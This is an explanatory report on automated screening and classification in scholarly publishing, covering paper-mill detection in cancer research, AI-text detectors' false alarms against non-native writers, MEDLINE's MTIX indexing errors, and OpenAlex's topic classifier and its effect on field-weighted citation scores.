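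The program flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.9%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022. The program flagged 36% of papers with first authors from China, 20% from Iran and 2% from the United States. Verduci Editore, which had one cancer journal in the data, had the highest share of any publisher, at 67%. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley had the most flagged papers, between 28,000 and 40,000 each, but their shares were around 10%.

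The share of these flags that are correct depends on which validation result applies. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of flags would be false, which matches the 4% false-alarm rate. With the 1% rate, only about 8% would be false. The flagged share of 9.9% implies that mills produced between 7% and 10% of the papers and that the program flagged between 20,000 and 110,000 honest ones, depending on the false-alarm rate.

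Both false-alarm rates may be higher for ordinary papers, because the controls were easy to tell apart from paper-mill products. A routine laboratory study of microRNA in stomach cancer probably looks more like a mill product than a paper in *Cell* does. *The landscape of biomedical research*, which mapped abstracts by similarity, found retracted papers concentrated in a few areas, including cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA. In one small region of the map, 11.8% of the papers had been retracted. Honest researchers working in that area write abstracts that closely resemble fraudulent ones.

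The risk is greatest for honest authors in China, but the study by Scancar and colleagues had too few honest Chinese papers to measure how often the program falsely flags them. Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers the program missed and 47% of the validation papers, which Scancar and colleagues see as a sign that it does not single out Chinese writing. This comparison proves little, because the 47% covers mill papers and controls together. Few controls were Chinese, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been, and a program that missed mill papers at random would give about the same result.

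The false-alarm rate matters because the program flagged 177,907 Chinese papers. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest papers, about 3,000 of those flags would be wrong, and if it wrongly flags 10%, about 33,000 would be. Even at the higher rate, most flags would be right, and about a third of Chinese cancer papers would come from paper mills. The overall trend could therefore be real even if the program is unfair to tens of thousands of people.

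Scancar and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and call for checks on a larger set of Chinese papers. They describe a flag as a statistical signal, not a finding of misconduct. A flagged paper may come from a paper mill or involve other misconduct, but it may also be original work that a mill copied or honest work modelled on mill papers, or the program may have flagged it by mistake. Nobody can tell which features of the text BERT relied on.

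The retraction data have weaknesses too. Publishers investigate fraud to different standards, and the program can detect only the kinds of mill paper that someone has already caught. The share of flagged papers stopped rising after 2022. Publishers may have become better at keeping mill papers out, but mills may also have switched to new templates or language models, and PubMed's listings for recent years were incomplete.

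### Detectors of machine-written text

Machine-written text is weaker evidence of fraud than a duplicated image. Many journals let authors correct their English with a language model if they disclose it, and some use detectors to find undisclosed machine-written text. Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector can't identify a copied source, so nobody can check its result against evidence, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out.

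Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word of a text. Language models tend to produce predictable text, so low perplexity suggests machine writing. But people with limited vocabularies also write predictably. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans', according to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026). All seven flagged the same fifth of the Chinese students' essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the Chinese students' essays after Liang's team had ChatGPT improve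 the word choices.

The study was small, and its essays were short and unlike research papers. Turnitin, which sells detection software, replied that its own detector showed a significant gap only for texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three types of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Their simplest detector, which counts words, wrongly flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren, a difference that could be due to chance. Learners of Czech make many grammatical errors, which make their text less predictable and outweigh the effect of a small vocabulary. This does not overturn the English result, because when the team measured Liang's original essays with a newer model, the Chinese students' writing was still more predictable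 than the Americans'.

The same word-counting detector also failed on academic prose, which is more worrying for journals. It made errors on only 1% of texts like those it was trained on, mostly news and magazines, but wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A detector that is accurate on one kind of text may therefore be unreliable on another.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested research writing directly in *Style as a Confound*. They took 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, each in its original version and in a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected, and ran 13 freely available detectors on them. For manuscripts from before 2023, which people almost certainly wrote, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%:

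| Detector | Original wrongly flagged | Edited version wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Paying for an editor would have more than halved an author's risk of being wrongly flagged by MAGE but raised it with Fast-DetectGPT. The choice of detector mattered far more than the editing. A false-positive rate near 100% may partly reflect a default threshold that does not suit academic text, which an operator could change. A detector with a rate near zero may still be poor, because testing it on human-written manuscripts does not measure how much machine-written text it catches.

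The test included no papers by native speakers, so it can't show whether they would have fared better, and it left out commercial detectors, which publishers are more likely to buy. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Still, the test weakens general claims that "AI detectors" are biased or that newer ones have fixed the problem. A journal needs the false-alarm rate of its own detector, on papers in its own field, at the threshold it uses. An earlier test on medical informatics manuscripts, which *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites, found rates of up to about 8% for some types of journal. At 8%, a detector would wrongly flag 400 of 5,000 papers by honest authors.

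### Honest authors

There seems to be no published figure for how many honest authors lose time or a publication because of these tools. STM's interception figures suggest that the Hub wrongly intercepts at most about one submission in 200, which would be the rate if every paper it intercepted were honest. This limit excludes papers that publishers delay and then clear, and those they reject on other grounds.

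In *谭春林：不能只凭AI检测结果退稿*, 孟 (2026) describes a case from Tan Chunlin, an editor at the journal of South China Normal University. An author had checked a paper with the university's thesis-screening system and got a low AI score, but the journal's system gave the same paper a much higher one. Both systems came from the same company, and Tan could not explain the difference. He believes a score should never be the only reason to reject a paper. When a promising paper gets a high AI score, he asks the author which AI tools they used and for what, and requests a fuller disclosure and records of the use. He advises authors to keep their drafts and prompts in case an editor asks for them.

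Authors can defend themselves against a flag only if they know about it. Three journals now use the cancer-paper classifier on submissions. Their editors never reject a paper because of the classifier alone, but they don't tell authors about a flag because mills could then adapt their templates. An academic who commented on van Rossum's post suspected that a journal had used the duplicate checker on one of their submissions. They worried about authors who abandon a revision and submit elsewhere without realising that the first journal still counts the paper as under review. The commenter argued that if publishers keep a list of offenders, they should tell the people on it and let them respond. STM replied that the checker compares only manuscripts under review and drops each one once an editor has made a decision, but this does not settle the case of an abandoned revision.

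Failing to catch machine-written papers also does harm. Munger (2026), a journal editor, writes in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* that three journals recently asked him to review papers that he was sure were largely AI-generated. The authors had disclosed little or nothing about using AI, and the editors declined to act. Munger was judging by the prose and could also be wrong. If he was right, reviewers were spending unpaid hours on papers that the authors had barely worked on.

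Publishers answer complaints about screening with a similar argument, that unchecked fraud also keeps honest work from being noticed. The publisher Karger told STM that the Hub lets its editors and reviewers concentrate on manuscripts that follow the rules. Fraudulent papers may also compete for readers after publication. Journal Metrics (2026) describes an analysis of 33,159 papers in 20 leading molecular oncology journals. A classifier flagged 12.3% of them, and the flagged papers had about twice as many citations as the others. Some of that advantage may come from paper mills citing their own papers, and some flagged papers are presumably honest work on popular subjects. But if most of the flags are right, fraud is taking a good deal of attention from real research.

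This is a strong argument for screening, but a weaker one for keeping flags secret or withdrawing papers that no person has read. An editor can do as Tan does and ask an author for drafts, raw data or an explanation without revealing which phrases the software flagged. Publishers could also record how each investigation ended and publish the totals, which would show how often their flags are right.

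## Assigning subject headings in MEDLINE

The US National Library of Medicine indexes MEDLINE, the database that makes up most of PubMed, using a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). Until 2011, people chose all the headings. Since April 2022, software has chosen them for every new record, and people check only some of its choices. Nobody notifies authors when their published papers receive the wrong headings, though authors usually get a letter when a manuscript fails a journal's screening.

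### What a heading does in a search

A heading brings together papers that use different words for the same thing. Someone who searches for the heading "Myocardial Infarction" also finds papers that use only the term "heart attack". Headings also help to keep papers that mention a topic only in passing out of search results. If an abstract says that a trial excluded people with diabetes, a word search for "diabetes" finds the paper, but a good indexer would not give it a diabetes heading.

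Check tags are headings that describe whom or what researchers studied, rather than the topic. There are 15, including Humans, Animals, Male, Female and a series of age groups. A trial with women and men gets both sex tags even if it doesn't examine sex differences. PubMed offers the tags as filters next to its search results, and people use them in searches far more often than other headings.

A searcher who ticks the filter for Aged, which covers ages 65 to 79, will not see any record without that tag, even if most of the patients in the study were 70. Anyone who knows the title of such a paper can still find it in the database, but the filtered results give no sign that it is missing.

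### From suggestions to full automation

In 2002 the library gave its indexers a program called the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), which suggested headings. It matched words in the title and abstract to the vocabulary and took headings from similar papers that people had already indexed. Indexers could ignore the suggestions, but their use of them rose from 16% in 2002 to 62% in 2014, according to figures cited in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025). In 2011 the library had the software do the first round of indexing for 14 journals, and people corrected the results. In 2019 it began a trial of full automation with eight journals, using a version named MTIA. It extended full automation to 40% of journals in 2021 and to all of them by April 2022.

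The main reason for automatic indexing was volume. MEDLINE gained 734,052 indexed records in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023, and human indexing cost roughly $10 a paper. The backlog peaked at more than 850,000 records. Articles that people indexed in the 2021 fiscal year waited 145 days on average, according to the National Library of Medicine, while the software generally takes about one day. Critics of automatic indexing have to weigh its errors against this delay, because a search by heading misses every paper that doesn't have headings yet.

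MTIA relied on a dictionary of headings, synonyms and trigger phrases, and on hundreds of rules that people had written over the years. For example, the word "patients" triggered the tag Humans, except in veterinary journals. The program did badly with figures of speech and ambiguous names, and librarians noticed that it had indexed Quaker parrots as Protestants. In April 2024 the library replaced it with MTIX, a neural network that learns from examples.

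### How MTIX works

MTIX learned from millions of records published between 2007 and 2022, whose headings people had chosen. For each new paper it uses the title, abstract, journal name and year, but not the full text. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) describes three models whose predictions the system averages. One is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. The other two are versions of BERT trained on biomedical text, and their input also includes the names of candidate headings. They accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the system sometimes cuts off the end of a long abstract. Headings with especially high scores become the paper's major topics.

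Because MTIX does not depend on exact phrases, it can assign "Hip Fractures" to a paper that mentions "hip and knee fractures". It assigns an average of about 13 headings per paper, while MTIA assigned seven or eight and human indexers assigned 10 to 15.

The National Library of Medicine (2024) compared both programs' headings with those that people chose for about 32,000 articles. MTIX had a precision of 76% and a recall of 72%. MTIA had almost the same precision, 74%, but a recall of only 49%.

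Check tags improved even more, with their F1 score (an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two) rising from 62% to 87%, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024). Performance was weakest on the tags for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people aged 80 and over, probably because abstracts often don't give enough detail about age.

In these figures, any difference from the human indexer's headings counts as an error, although two indexers often choose different headings for the same article. Sticco (2024), in *MEDLINE Indexing Update*, describes a check in which indexers reviewed MTIX's apparent errors on 185 articles. They judged almost two-thirds of its extra headings to be as good as the original ones or better, and only 12% to be plainly wrong. Counting the good ones as correct raised precision from 72% to 88%. But they judged almost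 two-thirds of the headings MTIX missed to be real omissions, and recall rose only from 67% to 69%.

From this check the library estimated that MTIX's true precision and recall are about 90% and 77%. The precision figure is plausible, but the recall figure looks optimistic because it is five points above the raw recall, and the check itself added only two. The library's own staff made these judgements, and the library had no plans to publish the details. Still, the results suggest that MTIX adds few irrelevant headings and that its main fault is leaving out relevant ones.

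MTIX does best on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy, and worse on psychology, sociology, policy and research methods. According to the library, human indexers agreed more about which papers concerned a particular disease than about which concerned an abstract idea, so the training labels gave the model a clearer pattern to learn for diseases.

People still review about a third of the records, usually within two weeks. They concentrate on clinical trials, systematic reviews, genes and proteins, and words known to be ambiguous, and also check random samples. These priorities reflect what PubMed's users search for most rather than where MTIX is weakest. A person would check the imaginary reading-app trial from Peru because it is a clinical trial, but probably would not check a study that interviewed the same patients about living with low vision, although its subject is harder for the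 software.

### Studies of the older software

Most independent evidence is about programs that the library no longer uses. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 publications, of which 41 appeared before 2020 and 42 had a first author who worked at the library. Overall F1 scores rose from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.74 in 2024. The review did not grade the quality of the research, and it found only one study of indexing in a language other than English.

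Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, used the oldest software in these outside tests, a 2011 version of MTI, because the library had not made MTIA available. They ran it on 20 records from 2000, before indexers received suggestions from software. Ten came from journals with high impact factors, a measure based on how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, and ten from journals with low ones. The software assigned an average of 16.6 headings to the records from high-impact journals and 10.2 to those from low-impact journals, compared with 13.5 and 11.2 for the human indexers.

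The software had no information about the journals' impact factors. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to subject matter, since journals of general medicine tend to have higher impact factors than those in nursing and other specialised fields. A nursing paper about job satisfaction did not receive the heading for nursing. It received "Climate Change", which its abstract mentioned in passing, and "Attention", because the abstract said some management models had attracted attention. Articles that received more headings did not always receive better ones. A *Lancet* article on dangerously high blood pressure received 26 headings where the human indexer had used four, and the highest-ranked ones did not describe its main subject.

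Human indexers had given six of the records both the Male and Female tags. In all six, the software ranked Male above Female, at an average position of 7 against 32.5, though three records accounted for nearly all of the gap. This ranking does harm only when the lower tag falls below the cut-off, because searchers see only whether a record has a tag. The software also missed the tag Aged on four records, none of which mentioned age in the title or abstract. Twenty records are too few to estimate how common these errors were, and the program has long been out of use, but abstracts that lack detail about age still limit MTIX.

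MTIA did poorly in a larger test. For *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, librarians took a random sample of records from February and March 2023 that no person had reviewed. Two of them independently listed each paper's main concepts before looking at its headings. Of the 711 records they assessed, 47% had inadequate headings, and 43% had no heading for at least one important concept. One study of flu vaccination after cardiovascular events had no heading for cardiovascular disease. The librarians did not compare MTIA with human indexing, which would also have fallen short on some papers, so the result does not measure how much worse MTIA was than people. It also does not apply to MTIX.

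### Human trials removed as animal studies

A missing tag does the most damage when a search excludes records that lack it. Systematic reviewers often remove animal studies with a filter that drops any record tagged Animals but not Humans. In *Filtering failure*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) ran Cochrane's standard search for randomised trials on records from 2021 and 2022, when the library was moving to MTIA, and screened everything the filter removed.

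| | Software alone | Software, then human review | Human indexer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records removed by the filter | 4,865 | 3,062 | 2,517 |
| Human studies among them | 205 (4.2%) | 69 (2.3%) | 56 (2.2%) |
| Randomised clinical trials in people | 67 (1.4%) | 7 (0.2%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Of the 205 human studies that the software mislabelled, 32 were probably mislabelled because their abstracts mentioned earlier research on animals. None of the human indexers' errors had this explanation. Other abstracts mentioned meat or milk, which put studies of diet at particular risk of this error, and a few contained phrases such as "click a mouse".

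The percentages are shares of the records that the filter removed, so they don't show what share of all human trials a review would lose. The three groups may also differ in other ways, since the library does not choose records for human review at random. But a sevenfold difference in the rate of lost trials is large, and the causes that Askin and colleagues identified fit a program that matched words without considering context. Curators were also catching some of the errors, as 14 records changed from "automated" to "curated" after the search, often because someone had added a human heading.

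The same team later compared MTIX with MTIA. According to Giustini and colleagues, MTIX was significantly more accurate at indexing human and animal studies.

### Apples and Apple

Wilson, a medical librarian, tested how well the software handled words with more than one meaning. In June 2024, she searched for every record that software alone had indexed with Malus, the genus of apple trees. Of the 1,705 records, 135 (7.9%) were unrelated to the fruit or the tree. Eighty used an apple as a figure of speech, as in "bad apples", 50 contained a name, most often that of the company Apple, and one mentioned Isaac Newton.

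Giustini and colleagues wrongly attribute all 135 errors to MTIX, which had indexed only 82 of the records, all of them correctly. If its error rate were 5%, about the rate among papers published in 2024, the chance of getting all 82 right would be only 1.5%. The improvement is therefore probably real, although a true error rate of 3% would also be compatible with the result. The study measured only precision, because its sample could not include papers about apples that lacked the heading.

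An irrelevant heading mainly wastes searchers' time, but it matters more when the right heading is also missing. Wilson cites a 2022 editorial in *Nature Cancer* titled "Tackling metastasis". In May 2025 its headings still included "Football" and "Athletic Performance", and none of them concerned cancer.

### How free-text words recover missed papers

Suppose MEDLINE contains 200 papers about living with low vision, and the software has given the right heading to 150 of them. A search for the heading finds those 150, plus 50 irrelevant papers with the same heading. The searcher then broadens the search to also include any paper with "low vision" or "partially sighted" in its title or abstract. This finds 40 of the 50 missed papers, along with 260 more irrelevant ones.

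| | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading only | 150 | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| Heading or free-text words | 190 | 310 | 95% | 38% |

The wider search finds 300 more records. Screening them takes about 65 minutes at 13 seconds each, the time reviewers needed in the study by Qin and colleagues. For a systematic review, that is little time to spend for 40 relevant papers, but a doctor looking something up between appointments may well search only by the heading.

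Real searches usually combine several concepts, so missing headings cause them to miss more relevant papers. If a search requires one heading for low vision and another for employment, and each is missing from a quarter of the relevant papers at random, the search will find only 56% of those papers.

The example may overestimate how many of the missed papers a free-text search would find. Human indexers worked from the full text, so they could add headings for topics the abstract left out, and searches by heading and by abstract words each found papers the other missed. MTIX gets its headings from the same title and abstract that a free-text search covers, so a vague abstract is likely to make both fail. If only half of the 50 missed papers contained the searcher's words, recall would rise to 88%, not 95%.

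The National Library of Medicine recommends that searchers use related headings as well as keywords. Someone interested in newborns, for example, should also search for the tag Infant. Authors can make their papers easier to find by using MeSH terms in their titles and abstracts, describing their study population explicitly and avoiding metaphors. This advice favours authors who know how MEDLINE works or have a librarian to ask, even though such knowledge is unrelated to the quality of their research.

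### Findings that appear only in the full text

The abstract of a painkiller trial might report only how much pain the drug relieved, while a table in the paper shows that four patients developed liver damage. A human indexer who read the paper could have added a heading for liver injury. MTIX would miss the injury because it has no access to the table, and a free-text search for "liver" in titles and abstracts would miss it too. A reviewer looking for the case would have to search for the drug alone and read all of its trials in full.

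When a user raised the problem of adverse events, the library agreed that indexing from abstracts could have this effect but had no specific advice. MTIX can sometimes predict a heading that the abstract does not mention, because it has learned which subjects tend to occur together. This might help with a drug's well-known side effects but is unlikely to help with unexpected ones, which would be the most important to find.

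Human indexing had limits too. Wieland and Dickersin reported in 2005 that MEDLINE's indexing limited searches for studies of the harms of oral contraceptives. Nobody seems to have measured how often human indexers added headings for harms that abstracts left out, so it is hard to say how much the change to MTIX has hurt searches for harms.

The library wants to use full text but lacks permission from many publishers, and many papers are too long for its current models. In earlier experiments that Wilson cites, feeding whole papers to indexing software lowered precision, presumably because papers mention many things they are not about. Software that processed the sections of a paper separately did better than software limited to abstracts. Authors can make a harm findable by mentioning it in the abstract, but they may prefer to feature the benefits.

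### Will the software fall behind on new subjects?

MTIX was trained on human indexing, but in 2022 people stopped indexing most papers. It may do worse as medicine changes, because new subjects will have few or no human-labelled examples.

Sticco said that MTIX can learn to use a new heading only from many papers with and without it, and that the library could no longer supply these because it had stopped indexing large numbers of papers by hand. In 2024 the library therefore assigned new headings by word matching and hand-written rules, using a system Sticco calls "MTIA-lite". If this system works about as well as MTIA did on the whole vocabulary, its recall would be nearer to 49% than to 72%. Searches by heading would then be more likely to miss a paper on a new subject than a paper on an old one.

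But new subjects were already at a disadvantage when people did the indexing. The vocabulary had no heading for climate change until 2010, and the National Library of Medicine warns searchers that it rarely adds new headings to old records. A search for a new heading therefore misses most of the subject's earliest papers, whether people or software indexed them. Word matching at least works from the day a heading is introduced, and it does well when authors have settled on a distinctive name for the subject.

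The shortage of examples is also not permanent. Curators produce new labels when they review a third of the records, although these are concentrated on trials and genes. Another AI system could label papers using a heading's definition, much as OpenAlex used a large language model to label papers for training a smaller one. The library said in 2024 that it would experiment with this kind of help. People would still need to check a sample of these labels for mistakes.

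MTIX could also become less accurate at assigning old headings, though more slowly, if researchers start to use different words for a familiar subject. The library does not expect MTIX to get worse over time and has not set a level of performance that would prompt it to act. Its published comparison used records from 2017 to 2022, so it can't reveal a decline that began later. Curators' corrections are an imperfect check because curators, like arXiv's moderators, see the software's output before they decide.

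The library left records indexed by MTIA out of MTIX's training data, but the people who indexed the remaining records had been using MTI's suggestions for years. MTIX may therefore have learned some of MTI's tendencies from their labels.

The library could measure the lag by having indexers read a few hundred random papers in full each year and assign headings without seeing MTIX's choices. Comparing MTIX's recall for headings introduced since 2022 with its recall for older ones would show how far behind it is on new subjects, and comparing results across years would show whether it is getting worse on old ones.

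## Assigning topics in OpenAlex and the metrics built on them

A wrong MeSH heading mainly hurts people searching for a paper, but a wrong topic in OpenAlex can also distort the paper's citation score. This matters because libraries, universities and publishers of university rankings use OpenAlex's free data.

### Building the topic list from citations

In *An open approach for classifying research publications*, Van Eck and Waltman of Leiden University describe how they produced the groups of papers behind OpenAlex's list. They assumed that papers connected by citations tend to share a subject. They took 71 million articles, conference papers, preprints and book chapters published between 2000 and 2023, along with the 1.7 billion citation links between them. An algorithm looked for groups with many links inside each group and few between groups.

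The method subtracts a penalty for every pair of papers that share a group, which stops all the papers from ending up in one group. A larger penalty produces more and smaller groups. With three penalties, the largest 100 times the smallest, van Eck and Waltman got 4,521, 917 and 20 research areas. The number of topics therefore depends on the penalty they chose as well as on the structure of science. They also required the smallest areas to contain at least 1,000 papers, which meant merging smaller specialities into neighbouring ones.

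The 4,521 areas had no names at first, so van Eck and Waltman gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, the titles of the 250 most cited papers in each area and asked for a label, keywords and a summary. This cost less than $50 in total. They thought the labels were much better than those from their earlier method but did not evaluate them systematically. Since the labels were based on only the most cited papers, some may not describe the other papers in their area well.

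OpenAlex adopted these areas as its topics but took the upper levels of its hierarchy from Scopus, Elsevier's subscription database. A language model placed each topic in one Scopus category, according to *Topic classification of synchrotron experiment proposals using the OpenAlex model* (2026). The hierarchy has 4,516 topics in 252 subfields, 26 fields and four domains. An average topic had almost 16,000 papers in the Leiden data, so placing one in the wrong subfield would misclassify thousands of papers.

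### Classifying the paper or its journal

Scopus assigns categories to journals, and each paper takes its journal's category. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that OpenAlex classifies each paper separately. If a general medical journal published the imaginary reading-app trial from Peru, Scopus would group it with trials of vaccines and heart drugs, while OpenAlex would probably group it with other research on vision.

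Classifying papers by journal lets authors know the category before they submit, prevents mistakes caused by vague abstracts, and keeps the category from changing when somebody replaces the software. But it works badly for multidisciplinary journals, including some of the most prominent ones.

Journals still have some influence on a paper's topic in OpenAlex, because the classifier uses the journal's name as well as the title and abstract. The same text could therefore get a different topic in a different journal. OpenAlex also counts each paper only in the subfield of its most likely topic, even if the paper touches several subfields. OpenAlex gives the example of a paper on the statistics of cancer trials. Two very similar papers of this kind could be put in different subfields because their abstracts differ by a few words.

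### The October 2026 classifier

Until October 2026, OpenAlex used a classifier trained to predict a paper's citation group from its title, abstract, journal and references. Its replacement, Qwen3-8B, was trained on labels from Claude Opus 5.5, which gave each work the topic that best matched its text. The new classifier does not use citations.

The topics kept their names, but belonging to one now means something different. Suppose a statistician publishes a method for counting animals, and the paper mostly cites and is cited by ecologists. The old classifier would probably have put it in ecology because of those citations. The new one might put it in statistics if the abstract is mostly about the mathematics. Both placements are defensible, but they rest on different criteria.

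OpenAlex compared the two classifiers in two ways. In the first test, two AI judges from different labs used titles and abstracts to choose topics for a random sample of works, without seeing either classifier's choice. The second test used arXiv papers, whose authors had chosen a category for them.

| Share of works where the classifier matched | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judges' topic | 24.8% | 81.7% |
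| The AI judges' field | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| The field of the arXiv authors' category | 75% | 83% |

The first test favours the new classifier, as OpenAlex acknowledges, because the judges did the same task that Claude had done when it labelled the training data. The old classifier had learned a different task, so its score of 24.8% doesn't mean that it put three-quarters of papers in the wrong citation group.

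The arXiv test is fairer, since authors chose their categories for their own reasons, and it shows a gain of eight percentage points instead of 46. But the gain may also be smaller because arXiv papers are easier to classify. They nearly always have a proper English abstract, while a random sample of OpenAlex includes datasets, works in other languages and records with only a title. OpenAlex says that the new classifier improved most on such works. If so, an arXiv test would miss much of the improvement. Running the judges' test on English articles with good abstracts would help to show how much of the difference comes from easier papers.

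Specialists rated the old classifier's topics more favorably than the AI judges did. The synchrotron study used proposals from scientists who wanted time at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, which produces intense X-rays for experiments. Three specialists read each of 209 proposals and judged the topics that the classifier had suggested, usually three per proposal. Precision was 56.0%, and 92% of proposals had at least one topic that was relevant by the specialists' average score. For 74% of proposals, all three specialists agreed that the same topic was relevant.

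This was an easier test, because a topic can be relevant without being the best match among 4,516, and the reviewers saw the suggestions before they decided. Proposals also differ from papers, and the facility's discipline labels replaced journal names. Still, the results suggest that the old classifier was more useful on detailed scientific text than its 24.8% score implies. The study recommended against using it without human oversight, although OpenAlex was already doing so.

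Some of the mistakes came from words that had little to do with a proposal's subject. One proposal mentioned a diamond anvil cell, a device that squeezes samples between two diamonds, and the classifier filed the proposal under research on diamond materials. Other problems came from the topic list, which has not changed. Reviewers found names such as "High-pressure geophysics and materials" confusing because they seemed to combine two areas.

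### AI labels and AI judges

Hiding the classifier's choices from the AI judges stopped them from just agreeing with it, but could not remove any biases they share with Claude. If all three models tend to file papers under the method used instead of the question asked, the new classifier will have learned to do the same, and the test will count those choices as correct. Using judges from different labs reduces this risk, but researchers disagree about how often different models share flaws.

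Human judges would not settle every case either. For *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (Kim, Holst and Ginis, 2026), two people and two AI systems judged whether 1,000 abstracts in OpenAlex were complete and meaningful. Agreement between the two people was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between one of them and OpenAI's Codex was 0.81. Both people rejected only five abstracts that both AI systems accepted, so there was little sign of a split between people and machines. But recognising a broken abstract takes less expertise than choosing among thousands of research areas, and AI systems could still make the same mistakes as each other when assigning topics.

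The new classifier also gives each topic a confidence score. According to OpenAlex, the score is at least 90% for about 64% of works, and the classifier is right on 94.5% of those. If these figures come from the same test as the overall 81.7%, it is right on only about 59% of the rest. An analyst can leave out the works with lower scores, but this would remove more papers from some subjects than others if scores vary by subject.

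### Faulty and missing information

Because the new classifier ignores references, it has less other information to use when an abstract is wrong. Kim and colleagues then checked 10,000 randomly chosen abstracts with Claude Opus 4.6, whose assessments had matched the human consensus on 96% of the first 1,000. Of the 10,000, 12% were faulty. Some contained only the conclusion, some stopped at exactly 200 characters, and others were a website's menus or a repository's upload log. The rate was 20.5% for papers from before 2000 and 6.5% for those from 2020 to 2025, so faulty abstracts are a bigger problem for studies of how a subject developed than for searches for recent work.

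The sample included only English-language journal articles with at least one citation. Kim and colleagues expect higher rates among other works but did not measure them. They also did not test how often a faulty abstract leads to a wrong topic. A clear title may often be enough to assign the right topic, though an abstract about something else could do more harm than a missing one.

The best evidence on how well OpenAlex classifies non-English works comes from keywords, which it assigns separately from topics and also rebuilt in October 2026. Jason (2026) reports in *OpenAlex keywords are finally good* that an AI judge rated 84% of the new keywords on non-English works as accurate, up from 19% of the old ones. Across all works, the figure rose from 44% to 91%. Chinese papers now get 74% as many keywords as English ones, up from 16%, while Portuguese papers get slightly more than English ones.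 According to OpenAlex's help page on topics, non-English works were among those that gained most from the new topic classifier, but the page gives no accuracy figures for them. If topics follow the same pattern, non-English papers are much better off than before but still at some disadvantage.

Topics can also be missing. In February 2026, *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* (Augustyn, 2026) reported that about 27% of the records in OpenAlex's downloadable data had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. Christos Petrou, another OpenAlex user, had noticed that the gap began in October 2025 and peaked in November, when he thought more than 80% of new papers lacked topics. OpenAlex added topics to 35 million works on 3 March. Until then, counts by topic would have made research on almost every subject appear to collapse in late 2025.

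The new classifier assigns no topic to about 10% of works. It can leave a work without a topic when its record contains too little information about its subject, so a missing topic is not always a mistake.

### How a topic changes a citation score

Mathematicians and cell biologists cite at different rates, so raw citation counts are a poor way to compare them. Field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) tries to correct for this:

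FWCI = citations received / average citations received by comparable works

The count covers the year of publication and the next three years. According to OpenAlex's *Citations* page, comparable works have the same publication year, type and subfield, and journal articles are grouped separately from articles in conference proceedings. A score of 1.0 is average.

Suppose the Peruvian trial receives 12 citations in its first four years. If OpenAlex assigns it to a subfield where comparable papers average 6, its FWCI is 12/6, or 2.0. If a few words in the abstract lead OpenAlex to assign it instead to a subfield where comparable papers average 15, the same 12 citations give it an FWCI of 12/15, or 0.8.

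A wrong topic within the right subfield does not change a paper's FWCI, because the average depends on the subfield. In the synchrotron study, reviewers rejected all of a proposal's topics in 73 cases, but in 55 of those they still found at least one of the suggested subfields relevant. Errors in other papers' topics can still change a paper's FWCI, because every paper that moves into or out of the subfield affects the average.

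The average also depends on which papers a database includes. If ten comparable papers have 60 citations between them, they average 6. Adding five uncited papers lowers the average to 4, which raises the score of a paper with 12 citations from 2.0 to 3.0. OpenAlex includes many uncited works that Scopus leaves out, which raises the scores of cited papers.

This may explain part of a gap that Samuel Mok found at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and described after Shabaninejad (2025), in *Adoption of OpenAlex FwCI*, asked other OpenAlex users about the metric. For the university's papers from 2017 to 2023, the average FWCI was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high in OpenAlex as in SciVal, Elsevier's tool for analysing Scopus data. Mok attributed the gap to how the databases define fields, because citations per paper were similar in both. But that similarity only shows that the numerator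 of the FWCI is about the same. Different field definitions and extra uncited papers would both change the denominator, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

Neither score is necessarily wrong, but a university could seem to have improved by half just by switching databases. Twente found OpenAlex's version good enough to cancel its SciVal subscription.

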